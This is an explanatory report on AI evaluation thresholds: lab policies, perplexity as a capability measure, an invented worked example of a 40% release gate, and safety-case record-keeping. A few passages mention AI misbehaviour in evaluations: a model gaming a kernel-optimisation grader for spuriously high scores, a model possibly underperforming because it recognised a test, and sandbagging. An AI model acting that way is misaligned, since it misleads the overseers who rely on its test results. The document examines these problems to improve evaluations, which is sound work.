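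Three days later METR published an outside review based on internal data and interviews. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A doubling meets the policy's threshold only if it is measured against progress before AI helped much and automation is a plausible cause. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also admitted that Anthropic's redactions, which cover a lot of the review, make METR's work harder to check.

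On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company explains that it relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. If Anthropic tends to notice an acceleration late, declaring the threshold met early makes sense because it provides some margin.

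Reaching the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the company should carry out ambitious security research, keep central records of its development work and publish reports that outsiders review. It has promised to delay a model only in the two situations that involve competitors. The 2023 policy would have required a pause if the next level's safeguards were not ready.

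On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, he called this a precaution and said that no incident or specific concern had prompted it. The company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve its alignment standards before training began, and it could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

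Anthropic could probably have continued without breaking its policy. The company's leadership chose not to, and they could choose differently next time. Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That policy might turn such decisions into rules.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds, November 2026

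Both companies have argued that caution puts a developer at a disadvantage when competitors don't share it. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common thresholds for all leading developers. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI can surpass people, and these could move as safeguards and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

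OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

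Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure on 22 November and published the company's figures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the figures come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code that the models had not seen in training. The third column below converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

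| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

One advantage of perplexity is that prediction can keep improving long after models get nearly everything right on ordinary tests, when those tests are no longer useful. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would not account for.

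Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a safety metric, and Pachocki lists several. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that he acknowledges perplexity does not correspond directly to useful tasks, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures give GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 similar scores, although OpenAI built them almost three years apart. Nearly all the improvement between them came after pretraining, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score would have let GPT-5.2 through.

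Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens are on average 20% longer, an equally good model will have a log-perplexity about 20% higher, so a score of 0.76 would become 0.91, the same as GPT-4's. Like the 17% oxidation limit for fuel cladding, the number is valid only for one method.

Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's data, with the text divided into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this a special case and suggested measuring prediction per byte of text instead, which would remove the problem with tokens. Companies would still have to agree on a sample that none of them had trained on.

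Microsoft supports publishing the figures, which is a weaker commitment than agreeing to a limit. Anthropic had not published its figures. thezvi urged it to, but noted that US securities law might make publishing them risky until mid-December because the company had just gone public.

OpenAI has not proposed a level for the first threshold and suggests only that passing it should depend mainly on whether developers can monitor their models reliably. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) notes that Pachocki's essay also gives no starting date. Leaving the level open is more honest than inventing one, because nobody has yet connected a perplexity score to an amount of harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

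Developers may still feel pressure to agree on a number quickly. The obvious candidate is 0.70, a round number a little below OpenAI's 0.76 and at the edge of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. That might be a sensible place to stop and check, but it would be a guess based on one company's trend on one sample of code, and developers who choose it should record that.

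## Re-deriving an AI evaluation gate: a worked example

To set a threshold by more than a guess, a developer has to work back from an amount of harm to a test score. The following case and its figures are invented. A company tests each new model on 50 tasks that measure a dangerous ability and blocks any model that solves 40% or more of them from release. Nobody at the company knows why the gate is at 40%. The records don't show whether anyone calculated it, so the rationale could be *never derived* or *unrecorded*. A week before launch, a new model scores 38%.

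The launch team has little reason to investigate the gate, since the model passed. But the model solved 19 tasks, and solving a 20th would have blocked it.

### What 50 tasks can show

The company wants to know how often the model would succeed at tasks of this kind, and a different set of 50 would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate this uncertainty. In the simplest case the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks. For 38% on 50 tasks it is 6.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 25% to 51%.

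The gate is well inside that range. A model with a true success rate of 40% would score below the gate about 45% of the time, and one with a true rate of 45% would do so about 20% of the time.

An interval of plus or minus 5 points would require 1.96² × 0.38 × 0.62 / 0.05², or about 360 tasks. Even that many tasks couldn't distinguish 38% from 40%. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, notes that a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise on a test with a few thousand questions.

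*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formula is unreliable on small tests. This hardly matters for 19 tasks out of 50, where a better method, the Wilson interval, gives a similar range of 26% to 52%. For 2 out of 10, however, the usual formula gives −5% to 45%, although a success rate can't be negative. The exact interval is 3% to 56%.

Running the model several times on the same 50 tasks averages out luck in its answers, but not luck in the choice of tasks. That second uncertainty is greater when tasks are similar. If the 50 tasks were really ten tasks in five versions each, and the model always solved all five versions of a task or none, the interval would run from about 8% to 68%.

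Some real tests are just as small. In November 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 45 hard software problems. The threshold was solving more than half, averaged over ten trials, and the model solved 21. If the 45 problems are a sample of such work, the interval for the model's success rate is about 32% to 61%. On a separate set of research tasks, the model scored 0.604 against a threshold of 0.6. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the capability it was worried about, and that a higher score would call for closer scrutiny. This sensible use of a noisy test resembles the screening limits for reactor vessels.

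The company in the invented case also has to decide which end of the interval counts, and this determines who has the burden of proof. If it blocks a release only when the whole interval is above 40%, the gate stops only models that score at least 54%. If it allows a release only when the whole interval is below 40%, a model has to score 26% or less to pass. With so few tasks, this choice matters more than whether the gate is at 35% or 45%.

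Anterola and colleagues use the lower bound in their proposed cyberattack gate. Their test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and the gate requires stronger safeguards once the lower bound on a model's rate of complete success is above zero. They chose a bound so that the result wouldn't depend on one noisy attempt. But one success in ten attempts gives an exact lower bound of about 0.25%, so a single lucky run would still trigger the gate.

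### Working back from harm

Anterola and colleagues suggest deriving gates for misuse from expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose people attempt the harm covered by the invented test 1,000 times a year. Without the model, 2% of attempts succeed and each success does $5 million of damage, so there are 20 successes and $100 million of damage a year. The company decides to tolerate at most another $50 million a year in damage, preferably after consulting someone who is responsible for the people who would suffer it. This allows ten more successes a year, so the success rate may rise from 2% to 3%.

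The remaining step is to connect the success rate to the test. Suppose that a model scoring 0% gives attackers no help, a model scoring 100% raises their success rate by 4 percentage points, and the help increases evenly in between. The permitted rise of 1 point is a quarter of 4, so the gate belongs at 25%. Other assumptions about the full rise give other gates:

| Rise in success rate from a score of 0% to 100% | Where the gate belongs | Added harm if the true score is 38% | Added harm across the 95% interval | Result for the 38% model |
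|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 25% | $76 million | $50–102 million | Blocked |
| 2.5 points | 40% | $47.5 million | $31–64 million | Passes by one task |
| 2 points | 50% | $38 million | $25–51 million | Passes, with the gate just inside the interval |

If the other figures are right, the inherited 40% gate is therefore justified only if the rise is a full 2.5 points. Anyone who wants to keep the gate now has to defend that figure, and a reviewer can ask what evidence supports it.

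This doesn't show why somebody originally chose 40%. A full rise of 5 points and a tolerance of $100 million would also produce 40%, as would many other combinations. Writing "derived from a 2.5-point rise" in the file would be a mistake, because it would give the number a history it may never have had, much like the aluminium story about the aircraft factor.

If the company thinks the three assumptions are equally likely, it should average the harm under each. The average is $54 million, which exceeds the tolerance, and the corresponding gate is about 35%. Averaging the three gates instead would give 38.3%, which would let the model through. That gate is too high because averaging the gates gives too little weight to the case in which the model helps attackers most.

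The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but a model that makes an attack easier may tempt more people to try. If attempts rose to 1,200, the permitted 30 successes would be only 2.5% of them. With a full rise of 2.5 points, the gate would fall from 40% to 20%. Anterola and colleagues warn that AI systems acting on their own could launch far more cyberattacks than human attackers could manage.

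Instead of blocking the model, the company could restrict who can use it. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through a company's servers, lower for vetted customers and higher if the company publishes the model's weights. In the 4-point case, the factor would have to be about 0.66 to reduce the expected harm from $76 million to $50 million. Releasing the model only to vetted customers might achieve this, but the company would need evidence that its vetting keeps attackers out. Anterola and colleagues call such figures audit targets, and their own exposure factors are guesses.

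A week is too short to measure the full rise, so the company can't tell which row of the table is correct. A restricted release seems the best choice if the vetting is good, and a delay seems best if it isn't. Keeping the old gate and launching is hard to defend, because the company would be relying on a 2.5-point rise that nobody has measured.

Anterola and colleagues didn't use expected harm to set their own cyber gate. They estimate that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated attack six times in ten, would add about $68 billion of harm a year, compared with a reference level of $1 billion. But most of that harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, and by the same estimates a model that never completed the attack would still add about $50 billion. A gate set at the first complete success would therefore trigger only after the estimated harm had reached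 about fifty times the reference level.

They defend the gate on other grounds. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first success marks a real change in ability, and zero is easier to defend than a figure such as 5%. Those are good reasons to pay attention at that point, and the dollar figures are only illustrative. But the work recommends basing misuse gates on expected harm, and it had to choose its only working gate another way.

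### How the meaning of a score changes

A score of 40% on a test of an AI model doesn't always have the same meaning, because it depends on software and data that keep changing. By contrast, air with 4% hydrogen in it is as close to burning today as it was in the Shuttle era.

**Prompting and tools.** A scaffold is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation for an AI system. The model's best result was a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup represents about 40 hours of expert work, so the choice of scaffold determined whether the model passed that mark.

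Scaffolds can affect safety scores just as strongly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a scaffold called map-reduce lowered the rate of safe answers on a test of truthfulness by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. It concludes that a single combined score is not a defensible basis for deciding whether to release a model, and recommends a table with a separate score for each kind of safety and each way of using the model.

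Performance also depends on the computing budget. On the simulated network attack, it improved by up to 59% when models could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues therefore make the budget and the test software part of their gate. The company in the invented case should check which tools its model had when it scored 38%, because that score is too low if customers will have better ones.

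Encouraging a model to try harder can also distort what a test measures. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a scaffold that repeatedly prompted the model to consider whether it could do more. On some versions of the kernel task, this often led the model to break the rules in ways the automatic grader missed. Anthropic called the results "spuriously high scores" and stopped treating those versions as reliable.

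Tests eventually saturate, meaning that models solve nearly everything on them and the tests can't show how much better the next model is. On Cybench, a public set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 60% and Opus 4.6 averaged 93%. Opus 4.6 also saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability. Anthropic said that these tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of autonomy, and that the model was in a "gray zone". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these research abilities are becoming harder to measure.

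Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, asking them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

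The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings, and Anthropic published the original answers. But Anthropic doesn't mention a similar conversation with the other eleven, some of whom might also have misunderstood the question. If it checked only the unwelcome answers, any corrections could move the result in only one direction.

Test questions can leak into a model's training data, and the model may then remember the answers. *Section 6*, a third-party summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card (the report on a model's tests), reports that Anthropic left out one benchmark because it couldn't resolve concerns about such leaks. The model's results on a coding benchmark held up after Anthropic filtered out problems the model might have memorised. Models that can search the web may also find answers during a test, and Anthropic blocked a list of websites when it gave Opus 4.6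 a difficult general-knowledge exam.

Suppose five of the invented company's 50 tasks had leaked and the model solved all five from memory. Without them, it solved 14 out of 45, or 31%. A leak makes a model look more capable than it is, so its first effect is to make the gate more cautious. But it also gives a company a convenient reason to discount a score that would block a release, so the company should decide how to treat leaked tasks before it sees the results.

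AI test results are harder to link to harm than cladding test results. Engineers could crush a ring of cladding and watch it break, but an AI test usually covers only part of what an attacker or a researcher would have to do. Anthropic says its research tests resemble short tasks a junior researcher might face in a day, which are much easier than doing the whole job over months.

Anterola and colleagues give two estimates of how often Mythos Preview-level AI would complete a network attack. The simulated attack suggests 60%. Multiplying the estimated chances for each phase gives 8.4%, about seven times lower. The phase estimates come from a different type of attack, which may explain some of the gap, but the paper does not resolve the disagreement. In the invented case, a sevenfold error in the full rise could move the correct gate from 40% to below 6%. An error in the other direction would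 move it to 280%, which is above any possible score, so the gate would never block a release.

### When there is no number to put in

Anterola and colleagues couldn't derive a figure for biological weapons because almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated attack in modern times. There is no useful count of attempts or successes, and the harm per success is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but nobody can check the estimates against past attacks.

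The available tests don't fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues found no single test that was independently validated, covered the whole process and still left room for higher scores. Many tests measure knowledge, on which models already score very well, while the main remaining obstacles are physical and practical.

Suppose the invented 2% success rate comes from three steps, all required, with chances of 40%, 50% and 10%. A model that made the first step certain would raise overall success to 5%. A model that instead raised the last step to 50% would raise overall success to 10%, but a test of the first step alone would miss this larger increase.

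The closest thing to a full test is a trial in which people work on a problem with or without a model's help. By Anthropic's measure, Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under a threshold of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so both the rise and the later fall may be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have performed worse because it recognised the test.

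Anterola and colleagues therefore say that a future gate would need expert estimates of how much a model helps with the hardest stages. The gate would trigger if a high estimate (the 90th percentile of a simulation) exceeded a ratio fixed in advance. They offer Anthropic's factor of 2 as an example. The estimates don't exist yet, and the factor of 2 would also be *merely inherited* unless somebody connected it to harm.

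In the meantime, companies use judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for its higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with a similar decision about a later model but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have no such number, but before testing its next model it could publish the disqualifying weaknesses and say how many would have to disappear, so that outsiders could check the decision.

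### Measuring the pace instead

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure how fast AI is improving. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and can add new ones as old ones saturate. Based on a model, they set the threshold at progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

They applied the calculation to Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. For the trend, they used an earlier pair of Claude models that also differed by 16 points but were released 357 days apart. Progress was therefore 357/134, or 2.66, times as fast as the trend, well below five.

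The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework. Anterola and colleagues adopted it as a minimum that all three companies could accept, and they show that it is comparable to Anthropic's threshold of double speed for a year. Five times normal speed for three months and double speed for a year both produce one extra year of progress. But a company that sustained four times normal speed for a year would gain three extra years without reaching the proposed threshold. The factor of five is *merely inherited*, and nobody has shown that harm begins at that speed.

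Measuring the pace of AI progress avoids having to convert a score into a number of attacks, but it looks backwards, because a new model's score reflects work done before that model could help. Progress could also speed up mainly because of more computing power rather than automated research. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress would be worrying whatever caused it, because defences against other AI risks would have less time to catch up.

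It doesn't remove the measurement problem either. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate in METR's November review was about 1.9 times, potentially up to 3. With a gate at 2, Anthropic is in much the same position as the invented company with its score of 38%.

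## Recording the reason so that it survives

The invented company's difficulty began when somebody wrote down 40% but not the reason for it. Engineers have several established ways of keeping a reason with its number, which differ mainly in how easily the two can be separated and in who can edit the reason.

### Where to put the reason

NASA's systems engineering handbook tells engineers to record a rationale in the same entry as each requirement. The rationale should explain why the requirement exists and list any assumptions behind it, such as reliance on a technology that has yet to be developed. For the explosives building with a limit of 423 pounds, it could read "the structure should withstand 635 pounds, divided by a safety factor of 1.5". If the design document disappeared, staff could still find the margin in that entry.

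A rationale field takes little effort to add, but people can fill it in without explaining much. "Carried over from the Shuttle" would have been an accurate entry for the 4% hydrogen limit on Artemis I. Readers would have learned from it that nobody had derived the limit for the new cavity, but not that the limit was there to prevent ignition.

Flight rules are decisions that mission controllers make before a flight about what to do if something goes wrong. NASA put the reasoning for each Shuttle flight rule directly below the rule, so a controller who had a few minutes to decide whether it fitted an unexpected situation could read both together. The lightning criteria are worse in this respect because their rationale is in a separate document.

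The technical specifications of a US reactor come with a companion text called the Bases. Federal regulations require licence applicants to summarise the reasons for the specifications, but the summary does not become part of the specifications. For a typical limit, the Bases describe the accident analyses that depend on it and the conditions in which it applies. A utility can usually edit the Bases without prior NRC approval if the edit doesn't require a change to the specification and passes the test in 10 CFR 50.59.

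This lets a utility correct a mistaken explanation without amending its licence. It also means that somebody could loosen a limit in practice by rewriting the reason for it while the stated limit stays the same, much as NASA redefined what counted as a failed turbine blade. The 50.59 test should catch the serious cases. The Bases are also only summaries, and a utility can have a good summary but lack the calculation behind it.

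### Goal Structuring Notation

In a set of slides on safety cases, Kelly (2011) gives the missing rationale behind prescriptive requirements as one reason to use them. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for safety cases, has a specific place for such reasons. An engineer starts with a claim, which GSN calls a goal, and breaks it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each one. Three kinds of note can be attached to a claim:

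- **Context** fixes what the claim refers to, such as an aircraft's operating limits.
- **Assumption** is a statement that the argument relies on without proving it.
- **Justification** explains why a value or an approach is acceptable.

Kelly and McDermid (1999), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give an example about a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Part of the argument, in words, is:

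- **Claim:** the system responds in less than 5 seconds.
  - **First supporting claim:** the worst-case response time is 2.7 seconds, according to an analysis of the program code.
    - **Evidence:** the results of a timing-analysis tool.
    - **Assumption:** the analysis uses the correct time for each processor instruction.
  - **Second supporting claim:** the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds.

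The diagram shows that the computer meets its 5-second limit with 2.3 seconds to spare, but it has no note justifying the limit itself. For a threshold whose reason might get lost, that note matters most. It might read "the fuel can overheat after 8 seconds" (an invented figure), and a reader would then know that the limit has a margin of 3 seconds.

Another of their diagrams includes the claim that a hazard has a probability below one in a million per year, with a note justifying the number as the limit for catastrophic hazards. A reader can learn from the note which rule the number came from, but not why one in a million is acceptable.

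### Tracing a changed assumption

Kelly and McDermid developed their method partly from discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. One of the problems they identified was that safety cases often left assumptions unstated, so working out the effect of a change took a lot of detective work. Their method has five steps:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case.
2. Find the part of the diagram that it affects.
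3. Follow the links to see which claims might no longer hold.
4. Choose a repair, such as new evidence, a design change or a narrower claim.
5. Rebuild the argument, starting from the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

In step 3, doubt about a piece of evidence spreads upwards to the claims that rely on it. Doubt about an assumption also spreads down to everything below the claim that the assumption belongs to. An engineer uses these rules to find everything that might be affected, then decides what actually is. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for deciding that a change has no effect, since a later reader may need to check them.

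Suppose somebody finds a flaw in the timing-analysis tool. The flaw undermines the 2.7-second result and possibly the 5-second claim, but the tests still support that claim. The engineer could accept the weaker argument for a while or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, the engineer updates that number and the 5-second claim stands. The margin between the two absorbs the change, and Kelly and McDermid compare it to a car's crumple zone.

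Suppose a supplier replaces the processor. The assumption about instruction times may no longer hold, and the test result is also in doubt because the testers used the old processor. The two lines of evidence back each other up if a tool is faulty, but new hardware can undermine both, and the diagram doesn't show this. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that engineers need a separate model for dependencies between pieces of evidence.

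The first step, noticing that an assumption has failed, is probably the hardest. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British trains. A safety case may assume that drivers respond to it, but if it sounds too often, they can get into the habit of cancelling it and carrying on. The assumption then fails even though nobody has changed the train, and someone has to watch the drivers to find this out because the diagram won't show it.

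*Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of such methods, reports that companies still do this work by hand, which is expensive and error-prone, and that the published methods flag more parts of a safety case than a change affects. This errs on the side of safety, but engineers who have to dismiss dozens of false alarms may miss a real one.

Jaradat, Punnekkat and Bate point out that changes often come years after a system enters service, when it is harder to tell which parts of the safety argument they affect. They propose using sensitivity analysis beforehand to show how much a failure rate can change before the argument needs review. The same idea works for thresholds, since it is easier to write down what would invalidate a number while the person who derived it is still around.

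### The Nimrod safety case

All these methods can preserve a reason that nobody has tested. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct in a part of the aircraft without fire suppression. Its makers and the UK Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230 (executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was both. The Ministry's project team later classified it as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly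 wrong. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. By the 3/*n* rule, even 30 years without such a fire could not have ruled out a rate of one every ten years. The fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, and the aircraft had received its permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989. The relevant record was therefore about half as long, and could not rule out a fire every five years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to do this calculation.

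In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the staff who flew and maintained the Nimrod had taken no part in its safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. He also warned that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can encourage circular reasoning, because the engineer starts with the claim that the system is safe and then looks for support. He had seen diagrams that were yards long, and thought people found false comfort in their complexity.

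His inquiry recommended calling these documents "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short and written with help from operators and maintainers. The new name seems the least important of these changes, since people can fill out a risk case just as carelessly. Involving maintainers is more promising, because they know where the aircraft leaks.

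He also agreed with two York academics, one of them McDermid, that it is counterproductive to try to reconstruct the safety case an old system should have had when it was new. They would start from the hazards the system has now. This warning is useful to anyone searching an archive for a lost rationale, because old documents can't show that a 35-year-old aircraft still matches its drawings.

A Ministry of Defence safety-case procedure includes a section on reviewing and approving assumptions. Such a review would have helped with the Nimrod only if somebody had listed the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" as an assumption.

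### An assumption register for Artemis

An assumptions register lists assumptions separately, so that people can review them without reading the whole safety case. *Assumption Management in Complex Spaceflight* (Mistry, 2026) proposes one for the Artemis programme. NASA issued the paper as a technical publication in June 2026, but Mistry wrote it as an intern at Johnson Space Center, and it is not agency policy.

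Mistry's main concern is what she calls assumption drift. A team makes a provisional assumption, other teams build on it, and after a few years people treat it as an established fact. She wants every assumption that could affect the crew's survival to have four things:

- an **owner**, who is responsible for checking that it still holds
- an **evidence threshold**, meaning how much evidence is enough to rely on it
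- **review triggers**, the events that should make people look at it again
- **retirement criteria**, the conditions for taking it off the list.

She includes five sample entries. One is the assumption that electrical power will be available on the Moon's surface where and when a mission needs it. Its review triggers include reduced output, a different landing site and a longer mission. These are good triggers because somebody will notice each of these events, whereas an instruction to "review regularly" would be much easier to forget.

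The samples also show how hard the method is to follow. None names an owner, though two note that the assumption needs one. They list types of evidence, such as test data, but don't specify how much would be enough, and none has retirement criteria. All five are still open. A template can be incomplete, but if nobody fills these gaps, the register will list concerns that no one is responsible for resolving.

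Mistry uses past accidents to argue for the method but does not test it. She cites a 2018 evaluation of a process for managing assumptions in software development, but results from software teams would be weak evidence about crewed spaceflight.

### Whether recorded reasons improve decisions

The evidence that recording the reason for a safety limit leads to better decisions later comes mainly from individual cases. Good records helped later engineers reassess the limits for fuel cladding and reactor vessels. But nobody used the recorded reasons for Ariane 501's software, and the Nimrod's safety case gave people unwarranted confidence.

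People usually study these cases because something went badly wrong or because the records were unusually good, so we can't tell from them how often a written reason changes an ordinary decision.

Researchers could test whether a recorded rationale helps engineers make better decisions by asking them to rule on a request to relax a limit and giving only half of them the rationale. If 40% of engineers wrongly approved the request without the rationale and 25% did so with it, the study would need about 150 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also include limits that are too strict, because a well-written rationale might lead people to keep a limit they ought to relax.

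For now, the best argument for recording reasons is that it takes so little time. An engineer who has just derived a threshold can write a page about it in an afternoon, while rebuilding a nuclear plant's design records takes years. This is not a reason to prefer any particular format, and a paragraph below the number may work as well as a diagram.

### A record for the invented gate

Suppose the company with the 40% gate delays its launch and re-derives the gate. It writes a new test with 400 unrelated tasks. It still hasn't measured how much the model helps attackers, so it treats the three earlier assumptions as equally likely. All the details below are invented.

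| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Attackers who use the model succeed more often at the harm this test covers. |
| Quantity | The share of test tasks that the model solves in one run. |
| Value | Block public release at 30% or more. |
| Derivation | The board accepts up to $50 million of added harm a year. At $5 million per success and 1,000 attempts, that allows the success rate to rise by 1 percentage point. A model with a perfect score would raise it by 4, 2.5 or 2 points, or 2.83 on average. 1 divided by 2.83 gives a true score of 35%. |
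| Quality of the inputs | Harm per success comes from past cases. The number of attempts is an expert estimate. The 4, 2.5 and 2 points are guesses. |
| Test version | Task set 3.0, with the tools that customers get and 100 million tokens per task. Staff remove leaked tasks before they see the score. |
| Validity range | Public access through the company's own servers, with no more than 1,000 attempts a year. The gate does not cover publishing the model's weights. |
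| Margin | 5 points, from 30% to 35%. This covers luck in the choice of tasks (about 4.5 points) and nothing else. |
| Owner | The head of misuse testing, by name, with a named deputy. |
| Review trigger | A trial measures how much the model helps attackers; attempts exceed 1,000 a year; customers get better tools; or six months pass. |
| Who may change it, and when | The owner may lower the gate at any time. Raising it requires new measurements and the approval of an outside reviewer, and nobody may raise it within 30 days of a planned release. |
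| Previous value | 40% on 50 tasks, either *never derived* or *unrecorded*. Staff searched the test archive and asked two former employees. |

The entry on margin is the one a hurried team would be most likely to omit or make vague. If the right figure is 4 points, a model with a true score of 30% would add $60 million of harm a year, which is more than the board accepted. A reader can work this out from the record and see that the company knew about the problem and chose to accept it.

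AI developers may soon have to go further. OpenAI plans to require a safety case, and researchers have proposed several kinds for AI systems. In the versions discussed in 2025 and 2026, the developer generally argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that it would not try to cause harm. The gate's record would support only the first argument.

Even for that argument, a safety case would need more than the record contains. It would have to show that the 400 tasks cover the main ways of causing the harm, and that the model was not sandbagging. In other industries, a safety case also assesses how much confidence the argument deserves, and engineers maintain the safety case for the life of the system. The record's review triggers help with maintenance, but the record does little to assess confidence beyond labelling some inputs as guesses.

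The record covers who may change the number and when, which a safety case can easily omit. It would make sense to use both, attaching the record to the 30% in the safety case as its justification. The company should keep the safety case short enough for the people who run the tests to read. Its top claim should be that the added harm stays below $50 million a year, rather than that "the model is safe", which would invite the kind of reasoning that Haddon-Cave criticised.

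Suppose a trial then finds that the right figure is 4 points. This is one of the review triggers, so the owner checks the derivation. The true score at which harm reaches $50 million falls from 35% to 25%, so the gate has to fall from 30% to about 21% to keep the same protection against luck. The owner also has to reassess any model the company has already released with a score between the old and new gates, because it would have failed the new one.
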